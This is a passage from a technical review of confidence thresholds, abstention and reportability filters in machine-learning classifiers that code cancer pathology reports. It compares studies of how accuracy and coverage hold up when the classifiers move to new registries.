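Accuracy on site and laterality was less than one percentage point below the 97% target, but each task had almost twice as many excess errors as histology. The network classified about 90% of reports on these two tasks, so even a small loss of accuracy affected many records.

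The network can't have assigned all five codes to more than 23.87% of reports, because it declined the rest on histology.

The network may have met the target on behavior because R4's reports were easier for this task. With four possible codes, the top probability is never below 25%, so a threshold of 0.001 would have kept every report. Coverage was below 100%, so the search must have chosen a higher threshold because accuracy on the validation reports was under 97% without abstention. At R4, by contrast, the network was right on at least 97.2% of all reports, even counting every withheld answer as wrong.

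### Why combining networks reduces confident mistakes

When a classifier abstains below a score threshold, confident mistakes cause it to withhold more correct answers. To exclude a wrong answer with a score of 0.98, the threshold must rise above 0.98, and the classifier then also withholds every correct answer with a lower score.

The usual training labels encourage such mistakes. A *hard label* gives 100% to the registry's code and 0% to all others. The training loss is

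L = −Σ yₖ log pₖ

where yₖ is the share that the label gives to code *k* and pₖ is the network's probability for that code. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling until the network gives the registry's code a probability of 100%, even if the report describes samples from several organs. A *soft label* divides the 100% among codes. If it gives half to the upper gum and half to the lower gum, the loss is 0.69 when the network's probabilities are also 50% and 50%, but 1.20 when they are 90% and 10%. The network does best by matching the uncertainty in the label.

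De Angeli and colleagues obtained soft labels from an ensemble of 1,000 networks that had the same design and training reports but started from different random weights. The networks tended to agree on clear reports. One ambiguous report described samples from the stomach, esophagus and colon, and the networks split into three groups of similar size, one for each organ. If every network gave 98% to its own choice and 1% to each of the other two, the combined probability would be about 33% for each organ. A single network would answer with high confidence, but the ensemble would abstain at any threshold above about 33%.

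Combining networks can therefore change which reports rank as most certain, whereas rescaling one network's scores usually leaves the reports in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that such rescaling does little to improve the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, and they recommend methods that reorder the predictions.

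A registry may not need 1,000 networks to get most of this benefit. De Angeli and colleagues counted the wrong histology answers that ensembles of different sizes gave with a confidence above 0.97. Most of the reduction came with the first ten networks, and the count leveled off at about 200.

An ensemble has to run all its networks on every report, and many registries have little computing power. The researchers therefore used *distillation*, which transfers what a large model has learned to a smaller one. They ran the ensemble on the training reports, then trained one new network with the ensemble's combined probabilities as soft labels. The new network takes no more computing power to run than any other single network.

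*Label smoothing* also makes soft labels but takes less computation. It moves a fixed share of the label's weight from the registry's code to all the other codes equally, whether or not the report is ambiguous. De Angeli and colleagues did not test it but expected it to make abstention worse by narrowing the range of scores.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, confirmed the harm in large image experiments but found a different cause. Label smoothing lowers the network's top score more when the answer is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which makes right and wrong answers harder to separate. Narrowing the range of scores would do no damage if their order stayed the same. With errors limited to 1% on ImageNet, a standard image collection, the smoothed models could answer almost nothing.

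### Coverage improved more than accuracy

On histology, the ensemble answered about 45,450 more reports than the single network, an increase of 43%. Its accuracy was 95.78%, compared with 95.12% for the single network, which closed about a third of the gap to the 97% target. On subsite, the ensemble raised coverage by 4.5 percentage points, but it raised accuracy by only 0.12 of the 2.57 points needed to reach the target.

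The threshold search explains much of this pattern. It holds accuracy on the validation reports at 97%, so a better classifier has higher coverage, meaning it answers more reports. Any shortfall in accuracy at R4 depends on how the new reports differ from the validation reports, and ranking the validation reports better does not necessarily reduce that difference.

All 1,000 networks were also trained on the same five registries. Varying the starting weights can reveal predictions that depend on chance, but not mistakes that every network learned from the same data. If R4 used a phrase or a coding rule differently from the other registries, the whole ensemble could assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

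The student kept between 31% and 40% of the ensemble's gain in coverage on the four tasks that missed the target, and its accuracy was slightly higher than the ensemble's on all four. On histology, it classified 14,710 more reports than the single network and made about 150 fewer errors. It may have fallen short of the ensemble's coverage partly because its soft labels came from reports the 1,000 networks had already trained on. The networks may have agreed on some of those reports because they had partly memorized the labels.

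The researchers trained only one student, so some of its advantage could be luck. Across 1,000 single networks, the 95% interval for average histology coverage was 23.77% to 23.97%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between networks. The student's 27.20% was about two standard deviations above the average, better than most single networks but perhaps not all.

De Angeli and colleagues estimate that a report takes about two minutes to read, so 14,710 reports would take about 490 hours. The actual saving would be smaller, because a registrar who must still find the subsite has to read the report even if the network has already supplied the histology.

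### Limits of the comparison

De Angeli and colleagues chose R4 because it had shown the largest drop in performance in their study of seven registries, *Class Imbalance in Out-of-Distribution Datasets* (2022). R4 is therefore not a typical new registry, and its shortfalls are more useful as a warning than as a forecast for the next one. The intervals are narrow, but they describe differences between networks tested on R4, not between registries.

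The results also omit how often the classifiers abstained at the training registries. The search set accuracy there at 97%, but without the abstention rate, readers can't tell how much manual work the move to R4 added. The single network abstained on 76% of R4's reports for histology. That would mean a great deal of added work if it had abstained on 60% of the validation reports, and none if it had abstained on 76%. The researchers did not publish the thresholds either.

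*Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification* provides the closest available comparison. It also used a 97% target, and on newer reports from the registries that had supplied the training data, coverage was 31.1% for histology and 40.3% for subsite. These figures are 7.2 and 5.8 points higher than the single network's at R4, which is consistent with abstention rising at a new registry. But they come from a different network and different confidence scores, and at R4 the choice of classifier alone changed histology coverage by ten points.

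The same study gives better evidence about the loss of accuracy. Its thresholds, also set on validation data, kept accuracy above 97% on all four tasks on the newer reports. De Angeli and colleagues had no separate test set from their training registries and used the validation reports both to decide when to stop training and to set the threshold, so 97% could have been too optimistic even for those registries. The results on newer reports suggest that this bias is small and that most of the shortfall at R4 came from the change of registry.

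Some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. De Angeli and colleagues read an unstated number of reports on which all 1,000 networks agreed on a code that differed from the registry's, and they judged every label they checked to be wrong. One report was labeled stomach, but it described a single sample and its wording fitted the esophagus. Registries label tumors rather than individual reports, so a registrar with access to other records could have had good reason to choose stomach. If such labels were more common in R4 than in the training registries, they explain part of R4's shortfall.

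### Would a higher target have worked?

De Angeli and colleagues write that a higher target accuracy would "easily" mitigate the loss of accuracy at a new registry. They did not test this, and the right target depends on how accuracy changes between registries at stricter thresholds.

The share of wrong answers may grow by the same ratio at every threshold. For histology, it grew from 3% to 4.88%, a factor of 1.63, so a validation error of 1.84% would become 3% at R4. Alternatively, accuracy may fall by the same number of points at every threshold. The table lists the validation target that would produce 97% accuracy at R4 under each assumption.

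| Task | Target if errors grow by the same ratio | Target if accuracy falls by the same number of points |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 97.72% | 97.94% |
| Laterality | 97.72% | 97.95% |
| Histology | 98.16% | 98.88% |
| Subsite | 98.38% | 99.57% |

A target of 98% would have been enough for site and laterality under either assumption. Coverage on these tasks was close to 90%, so the registry could probably have accepted losing some of it. The same target would have been too low for histology and subsite. For subsite, the permitted error on the validation reports is 1.62% under one assumption and 0.43% under the other, and the stricter limit could eliminate much of the remaining coverage. A registry needs correct codes for some of its own reports to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

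The search may also run out of candidate thresholds, because it stops at 0.999 and an overconfident network can give wrong answers higher probabilities than that. A finer search would help only if right answers still scored higher than wrong ones.

A frozen rule can fail badly when that ranking deteriorates, as a test on medical images shows. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of five networks to recommend a biopsy, recommend against one, or leave the image to a radiologist. They wanted at least 95% of biopsy recommendations to be for malignant nodules. At their main setting, the ensemble met this target on images from the original collection and left 31% of them to radiologists. On 614 images from another collection, the same setting left 63% to radiologists, and only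 62% of the biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules.

The researchers had originally chosen a stricter setting for the new collection. It left 84% of the images to radiologists, but only 77% of its biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules. That share did not exceed 77.3% at any of the three remaining settings. These results test a higher target only indirectly, because the settings changed how much disagreement between networks the rule allowed and kept the target at 95%.

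The new collection also had a smaller proportion of malignant nodules, 38% compared with 71% in the original. If the ensemble had recommended biopsies for the same proportions of malignant and benign nodules as before, this change would have lowered the share of recommended biopsies that were for malignant nodules from 95% to about 83%. The further drop to 62% means that the ensemble was also worse at telling malignant nodules from benign ones in the new collection.

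## Five ways of rejecting reports, compared on California and New Mexico

The thresholds in the R4 test let through too many errors, but a later study had better results in two other states, California and New Mexico. In *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification* (2024), Alina Peluso and colleagues compared four confidence scores with a DAC on reports from both states. The DAC kept its accuracy above 97% on all four tasks in each state. The four scores are harder to judge because the published tables list only the best one for each task and registry.

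The target was again 97%. Peluso and colleagues give a reason for this number: registrars who code reports by hand are about 97% accurate.

### Four scores from the same probabilities

For each task, an ordinary classifier gives every possible code a probability. Let p₁ be the highest of these, p₂ the second highest, and so on. The four scores condense the list into one number:

- **Highest probability:** p₁
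- **Gap:** p₁ − p₂
- **Entropy score:** p₁ / E, where E = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ
- **Bayes-beta score:** the estimated chance that an answer with this probability is correct

E is the Shannon entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. It is 0 if one code gets all the probability and 1 if two codes get half each. The entropy score has no upper limit and is about 12 when two codes get 99% and 1%.

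The Bayes-beta score takes more work. The researchers divide the validation reports into those the model coded correctly and those it got wrong. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for numbers between 0 and 1, to the model's probabilities in each group. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(correct | p) = f(p | correct) × P(correct) / [f(p | correct) × P(correct) + f(p | wrong) × P(wrong)]

where f is the height of the fitted curve and P(correct) is the model's baseline accuracy on the validation reports.

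The table applies the scores to three invented reports. The Bayes-beta column is based on three assumptions: baseline accuracy is 90%, the highest probabilities for correct answers follow a Beta(8, 1) curve, which peaks at 1, and the highest probabilities for wrong answers follow a Beta(2, 2) curve, which peaks at 0.5.

| Report | Probabilities | Highest probability | Gap | Entropy score | Bayes-beta score |
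|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.55, then nine codes at 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The highest probability ranks the reports A, B, C, from most to least confident. The gap ranks them B, A, C, because no other code in report B has a probability close to the leading code's. The entropy score ranks them A, C, B, because B's many rival codes raise its entropy.

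The Bayes-beta score has different values from the highest probability but ranks reports in the same order, so the model answers the same reports with either score at any given abstention rate. This happens whenever the fitted curves make a higher probability a better sign of a correct answer.

The frozen formula also depends on a baseline accuracy from the training registries. If baseline accuracy at a new registry were 80%, the answer to report A would have a 68% chance of being correct, but the formula would still give 82%.

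### The design

Peluso and colleagues trained their networks on 1,864,099 reports from Louisiana, Kentucky, Utah, New Jersey and Seattle, and used another 398,266 from the same registries for validation. They then tested them on three sets of reports:

- 371,820 later reports from the same five registries, all dated after 2017
- 131,050 reports from California
- 158,056 reports from New Mexico

The researchers compared how well a convolutional network and a HiSAN classified site, subsite, laterality and histology. Both models took up to 3,000 words or symbols as input. The researchers cut longer reports to the last 3,000, since the final diagnosis usually comes near the end.

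Each network came in two versions. With a *softmax* output, the probabilities for all codes add up to 100%, so raising one lowers others. With a *sigmoid* output, the network scores each code separately and can give 95% to one code and 93% to another. That answer looks safe if you consider only the highest probability, but the two-point gap between the codes suggests it may not be. On the later reports, the sigmoid version did best on laterality and the softmax version did best on the other three tasks.

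In the first experiment, thresholds set for 97% accuracy on the validation reports kept accuracy above 97% on the later reports for every score, network and task. The researchers left out the DAC because it sets its balance between accuracy and abstention during training and they could not hold it to exactly 97%.

The second experiment added the DAC and the two new registries. On the validation reports, the DAC reached an accuracy between 97.4% and 97.9%, depending on the task. The researchers tuned the four scores to match that accuracy, then froze all the thresholds.

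These stricter targets reduced the best score's coverage on the later reports by 3.4 percentage points for histology and 2.9 points for subsite, compared with the first experiment. Raising the target by about half a percentage point therefore sent between 10,000 and 13,000 more reports to people on each of these two tasks.

### Change over time and change of registry

The DAC shows most clearly what happened to a frozen rule, because the published results for each task come from the same version of the DAC on all four sets of reports. The numbers are from the paper's *Supplementary Figures and Tables*.

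| Task | Measure | Validation | Later reports, same registries | California | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Abstention rate | 16.2% | 14.5% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| | Retained accuracy | 97.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Laterality | Abstention rate | 16.0% | 14.4% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| | Retained accuracy | 97.4% | 97.7% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Subsite | Abstention rate | 68.3% | 63.9% | 62.0% | 67.3% |
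| | Retained accuracy | 97.6% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| Histology | Abstention rate | 77.4% | 74.2% | 77.7% | 84.3% |
| | Retained accuracy | 97.4% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 97.6% |

The later reports were easier to classify than the validation reports. On every task, the DAC abstained less on them and made a smaller share of errors. Peluso and colleagues do not explain why, but laboratories may have adopted more uniform formats, or the case mix may have shifted toward cancers that are easier to code.

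This complicates the comparison with the new registries, because the paper does not make clear whether the California and New Mexico reports also date from after 2017. They should be compared with the later reports if they do, and with the validation reports if they cover the same years as the training data. The next table gives the change in the DAC's abstention rate, in percentage points, for both comparisons.

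| Task | California, against validation | California, against later reports | New Mexico, against validation | New Mexico, against later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | +0.1 | +1.8 | +3.6 | +5.3 |
| Laterality | +4.1 | +5.7 | +4.0 | +5.6 |
| Subsite | −6.3 | −1.9 | −1.0 | +3.4 |
| Histology | +0.3 | +3.5 | +6.9 | +10.1 |

Some results hold under either comparison. Abstention on laterality rose by at least four points in both states, and in New Mexico it also rose for site and histology. In California, abstention on subsite fell without a loss of accuracy, so a new registry can be easier than the training registries on one task and harder on another.

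Abstention changed most on histology in New Mexico, where the DAC answered 15.7% of reports, compared with 25.8% of the later reports from the training registries. By the formula for errors per 100,000 incoming reports, the number of wrong codes fell from about 490 to 380. New Mexico resembles registry A in the invented example at the start, because its staff have more reports to code but its files are no less accurate.

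An earlier DAC did worse in Utah and New Jersey, where Dhaubhadel and colleagues found that it both abstained more and made more errors on most tasks. They had trained it on about 190,000 reports from two registries, while Peluso and colleagues used almost ten times as many from five. The greater variety may have helped the Peluso DAC recognize more kinds of difficult text. The studies also differ in their test states and accuracy targets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

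### Why the authors call the new-registry results "more complex"

On the validation and later reports, all four scores met the 97% target with less abstention than the DAC. For the new registries, Peluso and colleagues call interpreting the results "more complex" and claim only that the best score that reached 97% abstained less than the DAC. The supplement supports this claim in six of eight cases.

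| Registry and task | Best score | Abstention rate, best score | Abstention rate, DAC | Retained accuracy, best score | Retained accuracy, DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, site | Highest probability | 13.7% | 16.3% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| California, laterality | Gap | 21.1% | 20.1% | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| California, subsite | Highest probability | 60.7% | 62.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| California, histology | Bayes-beta | 75.6% | 77.7% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
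| New Mexico, site | Highest probability | 15.6% | 19.8% | 97.0% | 97.9% |
| New Mexico, laterality | Gap | 16.0% | 20.0% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| New Mexico, subsite | Gap | 65.7% | 67.3% | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| New Mexico, histology | Gap | 86.8% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 97.6% |

The DAC abstained less on laterality in California and on histology in New Mexico.

Even the six favorable cases are hard to interpret, because the methods no longer have the same accuracy. The researchers had matched each score's accuracy to the DAC's on the validation reports, so less abstention there meant a better method. For site in New Mexico, rejecting reports by their highest probability led to 4.2 percentage points less abstention than the DAC, but accuracy was 0.9 points lower. Per 100,000 reports, the model would answer about 4,200 more and enter about 850 more wrong codes. That is about one more wrong code for every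 five extra answers, which is too many for a registry that wants 97% accuracy.

Another problem is that the researchers used the correct codes to choose the best score, and a registry that adopts a frozen rule doesn't have those codes. For each task and registry, they picked the combination of score and network that abstained least among those that reached 97%. The table omits combinations that missed this target, so it is no evidence that a score chosen in advance would have reached it.

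The two cases that favor the DAC suggest that some combinations missed the 97% accuracy target. For histology, the best combination used the softmax version of the HiSAN on the validation reports, the later reports and the California reports. In New Mexico, it used the sigmoid version and abstained on 86.8% of reports. So with the softmax version, all four scores must have either missed the target or abstained on even more reports. The first is more likely, since a softmax DAC abstained on only 84.3% and the scores usually abstain less than the DAC. Laterality in California is similar, except that the best combination switched from the sigmoid version to the softmax version. According to a caption in the paper, accuracy was above the target in both states. For histology in New Mexico, that can be true of all the softmax results only if every score abstained more than the DAC.

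Peluso and colleagues recommend the gap and the entropy score as the most effective. In the two new states, the gap performed best in four cases, the highest probability in three, the Bayes-beta score in one, and the entropy score in none. With so few cases and such small differences, these counts are a weak reason to prefer any one score.

Research on other data suggests that a better score can still help. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposed scores based on the margin between the leading classes and found them more reliable than existing scores on various classification tasks. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh) reported similar success on vision and language tasks with likelihood ratios, which compare how probable an input is among correct predictions and among wrong ones. The Bayes-beta score makes the same comparison but uses only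 the model's probability, which may be too little information to improve the ranking.

### Codes that disappear after rejection

Abstention can also remove whole categories from a model's output. For subsite, the later reports contained 312 codes. With the entropy score, the model classified 138,949 reports and used 132 of these codes. The DAC classified 134,152 reports and used 108. Accuracy was 98% in both cases.

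Under the entropy score, registrars would therefore have to code every report for the other 180 subsites. The 132 is a generous count, because it includes any code the model assigns to at least one report. If a registry used only automatic codes for early statistics, those statistics would show no cases of many rare cancers, even if overall accuracy were excellent.

The researchers still retained some predictions for certain rare codes. In the supplement's sample of seven subsites, these include four with at most 500 reports each, such as the parathyroid gland and the ileum (part of the small intestine).

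The four scores retained at least as many codes as the DAC, both at the training registries and in the new states. The difference may arise because the DAC's training gives less weight to reports on which the network abstains. Rare cancers are hard to classify at first, so the network may stop learning about them early. Peluso and colleagues observe that the DAC seems to favor correct answers for the most common codes, but they did not test this explanation.

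Accuracy on a common code can also be lower than the overall 97%. In the same sample, the DAC assigned C341, the upper lobe of the lung, to 6,043 reports and was right on 5,742 of them, or 95%. It found about 35% of the 16,551 reports with this code. Peluso and colleagues acknowledge that good overall results may come at the expense of particular subgroups.

### Why the results were better than at R4

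Peluso and colleagues used different networks, accuracy targets and registries from De Angeli and colleagues, and each difference could have contributed to the better results.

The accuracy target explains part of the gap. The thresholds at R4 left no room for accuracy to drop, whereas the stricter thresholds in Peluso and colleagues' second experiment left some.

For site, the highest-probability score succeeded in New Mexico only because of the extra margin. The researchers had tuned it to 97.9% accuracy, and its accuracy in New Mexico was 97.0%, a drop of 0.9 points. A single network with the same kind of score lost about as much at R4 (0.94 points), but it started from a lower level. The New Mexico result was borderline, with a 95% confidence interval from 96.9% to 97.1%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the method treats reports as independent although several may describe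 the same tumor.

The margin was too small to explain the results on the other tasks, so something else must have limited the loss of accuracy. If accuracy had fallen by as many points as it did at R4, it would have been about 96.5% for laterality, 95.5% for histology and 95.0% for subsite. But the DAC's accuracy was never more than 0.2 points below its validation level in either state.

The choice of registries is the best-supported explanation. In their earlier study, De Angeli and colleagues held out each of seven registries in turn, including California and New Mexico, and R4 had the largest drop. R4 can't be California, which supplied no reports to the later R4 test. It is probably not New Mexico either, because R4 had 441,732 reports and New Mexico supplied only 158,056 to Peluso and colleagues' larger data set. If R4 is neither state, both states had smaller drops than R4 with the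 same convolutional network, and R4 was one of the five registries on which Peluso and colleagues trained. They would then have tested their thresholds on two easier registries but not on the hardest one.

In that earlier study, De Angeli and colleagues found that moving to a new registry lowered the convolutional network's baseline accuracy on average from 80.1% to 77.5% for histology and from 71.3% to 67.2% for subsite.

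The evidence about the network's design is weaker. All the best results in California and New Mexico came from a HiSAN, whereas the R4 test used a convolutional network. Peluso and colleagues found that the HiSAN was usually more accurate, but a more accurate network can still lose accuracy at a new registry. Their convolutional network also stayed above 97% on the later reports, so it met its targets on some unfamiliar data. The amount of training data is an unlikely explanation, because the R4 networks were also trained on about 1.5 million reports from five registries.

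Researchers could separate these explanations by holding out each registry in turn, training both networks on the rest, and setting every threshold to exactly 97%. If the HiSAN also missed the target at R4, the registry would be the main cause. If the HiSAN met the target there and the convolutional network did not, network design would matter more than these results suggest.

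## A Seattle-trained filter put to work in Kentucky

The models in the last three sections code reports that a registry has already decided to keep. Kentucky's registry used a filter trained in Seattle for that earlier decision. Its staff had to read so many irrelevant reports that Hands and colleagues trained a replacement on Kentucky data. On their test set, the replacement almost halved the number of irrelevant reports sent to staff and missed fewer reportable ones. But the Seattle filter had helped to select that test set, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

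### A filter that always answers

The filter is OncoID, a hierarchical self-attention network (HiSAN) from the MOSSAIC project. It labels each pathology report as reportable or non-reportable. A reportable one concerns a cancer the registry must record. OncoID does not abstain. Staff receive the reports it labels reportable, and the rest leave the workflow. According to SEER's manual, the software takes follow-up information on known patients from the rejected reports, and a registry may then have the software delete those reports.

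A filter that classifies every report has no abstention rate. The comparable measure of the work it creates for people is the *false-positive rate*, the share of non-reportable reports that it passes to them. The *false-negative rate* is the share of reportable reports that it rejects. These errors are similar to wrong codes entered without review, but they can be harder to discover because nobody may ever open the rejected reports.

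The filter was very accurate in Seattle. The National Cancer Institute described a version trained on about 3.8 million Seattle reports that was 99.8% accurate on a random test set. A version trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 was 99.7% accurate on reports from the next two years, so it lost little accuracy over time. Hands and colleagues reported that the original model was 98.6% accurate in Seattle.

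They then tested the version in use in Kentucky on 418,166 reports held out from training, of which 154,580 were labeled reportable. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and rounded to the nearest ten.

| | Seattle model | Kentucky model |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 18.3% | 9.7% |
| False-negative rate | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Non-reportable reports sent to staff | 48,240 | 25,570 |
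| Reportable reports missed | 1,550 | 460 |
| All reports sent to staff | 201,270 | 179,680 |

The local model would have saved staff about 22,700 needless reviews and caught about 1,100 more reportable reports. Total reading would have fallen by only 11%, because most reports in the queue are reportable and staff would have to read them under either model.

By these counts, the Seattle model was 88% accurate in Kentucky, about ten points lower than in Seattle. Some of that drop may come from the labels and the mix of reports in the Kentucky test, both of which greatly affect the result.

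### How Kentucky trained its own filter

Until November 2023, an outside company's software filtered Kentucky's reports before the registry received them. Since then, most facilities have sent the registry all their reports, and the Seattle model has filtered them. A registrar sorts the reports that get through either filter into categories such as "Needs Review", "History of Cancer" and "No Cancer". The registrar works fast and keeps any report that might describe a cancer. Hands and colleagues reduced these categories to two labels, reportable and non-reportable.

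They drew on three groups of reports:

- **Linked reports**, which staff had connected to a registered cancer. The researchers balanced these by cancer site and held out 20%.
- **Unlinked reports**, which a registrar had categorized but nobody had connected to a case. The researchers balanced these by category and held out 10%.
- **Seattle rejections**, which the Seattle model had labeled non-reportable and no person had checked. The researchers sampled these by facility and used them only for testing.

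The different percentages brought the ratio of linked to unlinked reports closer to what the registry receives in practice. The Seattle rejections were included for the same reason, since a filter in production processes many plainly irrelevant reports. The other two groups supplied 1,380,533 reports for building the model.

A registry would rather read several irrelevant reports than lose a cancer, so the researchers tried loss weights that, in effect, made a missed reportable report cost the network 15 or 30 times as much in training as a needless pass. If a report has a probability *p* of being reportable and the weight is *w*, the network's best output for "reportable" is

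*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

This exceeds one half when *p* is greater than 1/(*w* + 1). Ideally, then, an unweighted network passes a report that is more likely than not to be reportable. With a weight of 15, it passes any report whose probability of being reportable is above about 6%, and with a weight of 30, any above about 3%.

| Weight | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Needless reviews | Missed reports |
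|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.4% | 5,540 | 3,710 |
| 15:1 | 9.7% | 0.3% | 25,570 | 460 |
| 30:1 | 12.8% | 0.2% | 33,740 | 310 |

Raising the weight from none to 15:1 adds about six needless reviews for each additional reportable report caught. Raising it further to 30:1 adds roughly 50 for each. Hands and colleagues chose 15:1 because it had the lowest false-negative rate among the options with a false-positive rate under 10%. They chose it using the same reports as in the final comparison. This normally makes a model's results look better than they should, but with three candidates and over 400,000 reports the effect should be tiny.

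The Seattle model in production used a weight of 10:1. A lower weight should make a filter pass fewer irrelevant reports and miss more reportable ones, so the difference in weights may explain part of why the Kentucky model missed fewer reportable ones. It can't explain why the Kentucky model also caused fewer needless reviews, because it should have had the opposite effect.

### Differences within one state

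The Kentucky-trained filter did not work equally well for every laboratory in the state. Among reports the Seattle-trained filter had rejected, the Kentucky model's false-positive rate averaged 4.6% but varied so much between facilities that Hands and colleagues plotted it on a logarithmic scale. The rate did not depend on how many reports a facility sent. The researchers suggest that high rates at some facilities may reflect not only differences in wording but also a narrow range of diagnosed cancers on which the model does poorly. A filter that works well on average across the state can therefore still send staff many irrelevant reports from one laboratory.

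The miss rate also varied by cancer site. Among linked reports, the local model missed 0.01% of those on breast cancer, 0.05% on lung cancer, and none for 45 cancer sites. The highest rates were for cancers that are rare in Kentucky's data, such as those of the tongue, mouth and gum.

By definition, the Seattle model had rejected every report in the third group. When the researchers ran it on those reports again at the same registry for the final comparison, it passed 1.8% of them, or about 3,800. The model had not changed, but updates to the programs that extract text from laboratory messages, and changes in how laboratories structured those messages, had altered its input.

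### Test reports that the Seattle model had selected

Hands and colleagues do not list the size of each group in the test set, but their error rates imply it. About 54,000 of the non-reportable reports had a label from a registrar. The other 209,000, half of the test set, were Seattle rejections.

| Group | Reportable | Non-reportable | False-positive rate, Seattle model | False-positive rate, Kentucky model |
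|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 97,000 | 2,600 | 88.4% | 78.9% |
| Unlinked | 57,000 | 52,000 | 81.6% | 26.5% |
| Seattle rejections | 0 | 209,000 | 1.8% | 4.6% |

The Seattle model's overall false-positive rate of 18.3% combines a rate of 81.9% on reports that registrars had labeled with a rate of 1.8% on the model's own rejections. Neither is a fair measure. Since November 2023, an irrelevant report from most facilities could reach a registrar only if the Seattle model had wrongly passed it, so the labeled group overrepresents that model's mistakes. The scoring also treats every rejection as correct, which biases the second rate downward.

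A hypothetical example shows how the labeled reports alone can mislead. Filters A and B each pass 10% of irrelevant reports, and their mistakes are independent. Filter A screens 10,000 irrelevant reports and passes 1,000, which staff read and label. On those 1,000 reports, the false-positive rate is 100% for A and 10% for B. B looks ten times better, but it would also have passed 900 of the 9,000 reports that A rejected, so the two filters have the same false-positive rate overall.

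Hands and colleagues call the contrast on registrar-labeled reports, 81.9% against 29.0%, "even more striking" than the overall result. This kind of selection could explain much of the contrast. The contrast is more useful for a different plan, in which the local model rechecks reports that the Seattle model has passed, since those are the reports it would process.

Including the rejected reports corrects for the selection only if they appear in the same proportion as in the incoming feed. The researchers included about one rejected report for every report a registrar had labeled, but they do not say how many reports the Seattle model rejects in practice. The next table varies the ratio of rejected to labeled reports and keeps the error rate in each group fixed.

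| Seattle rejections per registrar-labeled report | False-positive rate, Seattle model | False-positive rate, Kentucky model | Reduction in needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as tested) | 18.3% | 9.7% | 47% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 7.4% | 33% |
| 3.5 | 7.3% | 6.3% | 14% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | none |

A ratio well above 1 is plausible. In British Columbia, a rule-based filter rejects about 3.5 reports for each one it passes, according to figures in *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2024). About 16% of the reports that enter that filter are reportable, compared with 37% of Kentucky's test set. Kentucky's feed may contain a higher share of cancers because some facilities still filter their reports before sending them. Even so, the saving of 22,700 reviews could be much smaller on the full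 feed.

The Seattle model's true false-negative rate is probably above 1.0%, because the way the test set was built can only bias the measured rate downward. If the model wrongly rejected a report after November 2023, that report could enter the test set only as a Seattle rejection, so the scoring counts the mistake as a correct answer. If the Kentucky model catches the same report, the scoring counts a false positive. Some of the Kentucky model's 9,600 apparent false positives in this group may therefore be cancers that the Seattle model missed. The Seattle model's measured misses must come mostly from reports that the older software had let through, or from the changes in text extraction.

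Medical statisticians call this problem partial verification bias. It arises when doctors check most positive test results but few negative ones. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan finds 91% of cancers (50 of 55). If the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan finds only 57% of cancers.

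The remedy is to check a random sample of the negatives and scale up the result. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested this in simulations where reviewers checked every positive and a planned sample of negatives. The method removed most of the bias but still overstated the share of true cases found by about half a percentage point, which is a lot for a filter that misses around 1% of cancers. SEER's software can already set aside a random selection of rejected reports before deleting the rest, so a registry could collect this sample in its normal workflow. The section on local tests covers how large the sample should be.

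Gondara and colleagues' own model has a similar limitation. It rechecks reports that the rule-based filter has passed, to remove about 38,000 irrelevant reports a year from the 127,000 that registrars would otherwise read. In tests, it kept 98% of the reportable reports, all of which had already passed the filter. The filter misses up to 1% of reportable reports, so the two together keep about 97%.

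### A blinded review of 600 reports

Hands and colleagues checked some of the Seattle rejections. They drew 300 reports labeled reportable and 300 labeled non-reportable from the test set, and 243 of those labeled non-reportable were Seattle rejections. Two registrars who had not assigned the original labels classified each report independently, and a third settled disagreements.

None of the 243 sampled rejections was reportable. This is reassuring, but a sample of that size with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, the 209,000 rejections would include 2,500 missed reports, more than the 1,550 in the published comparison, and the Seattle model's false-negative rate could be as high as 2.6%.

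The "reportable" labels were much less accurate. The reviewers reclassified 62 of the 300 "reportable" reports as non-reportable, and only one "No Cancer" report, which contained the words "New diagnosis CML" (chronic myeloid leukemia), as reportable. The estimated share of reportable reports in the sample fell from 0.500 to 0.398. Neither number estimates the share in Kentucky's feed, because the researchers had chosen a sample in which half the reports were originally labeled reportable.

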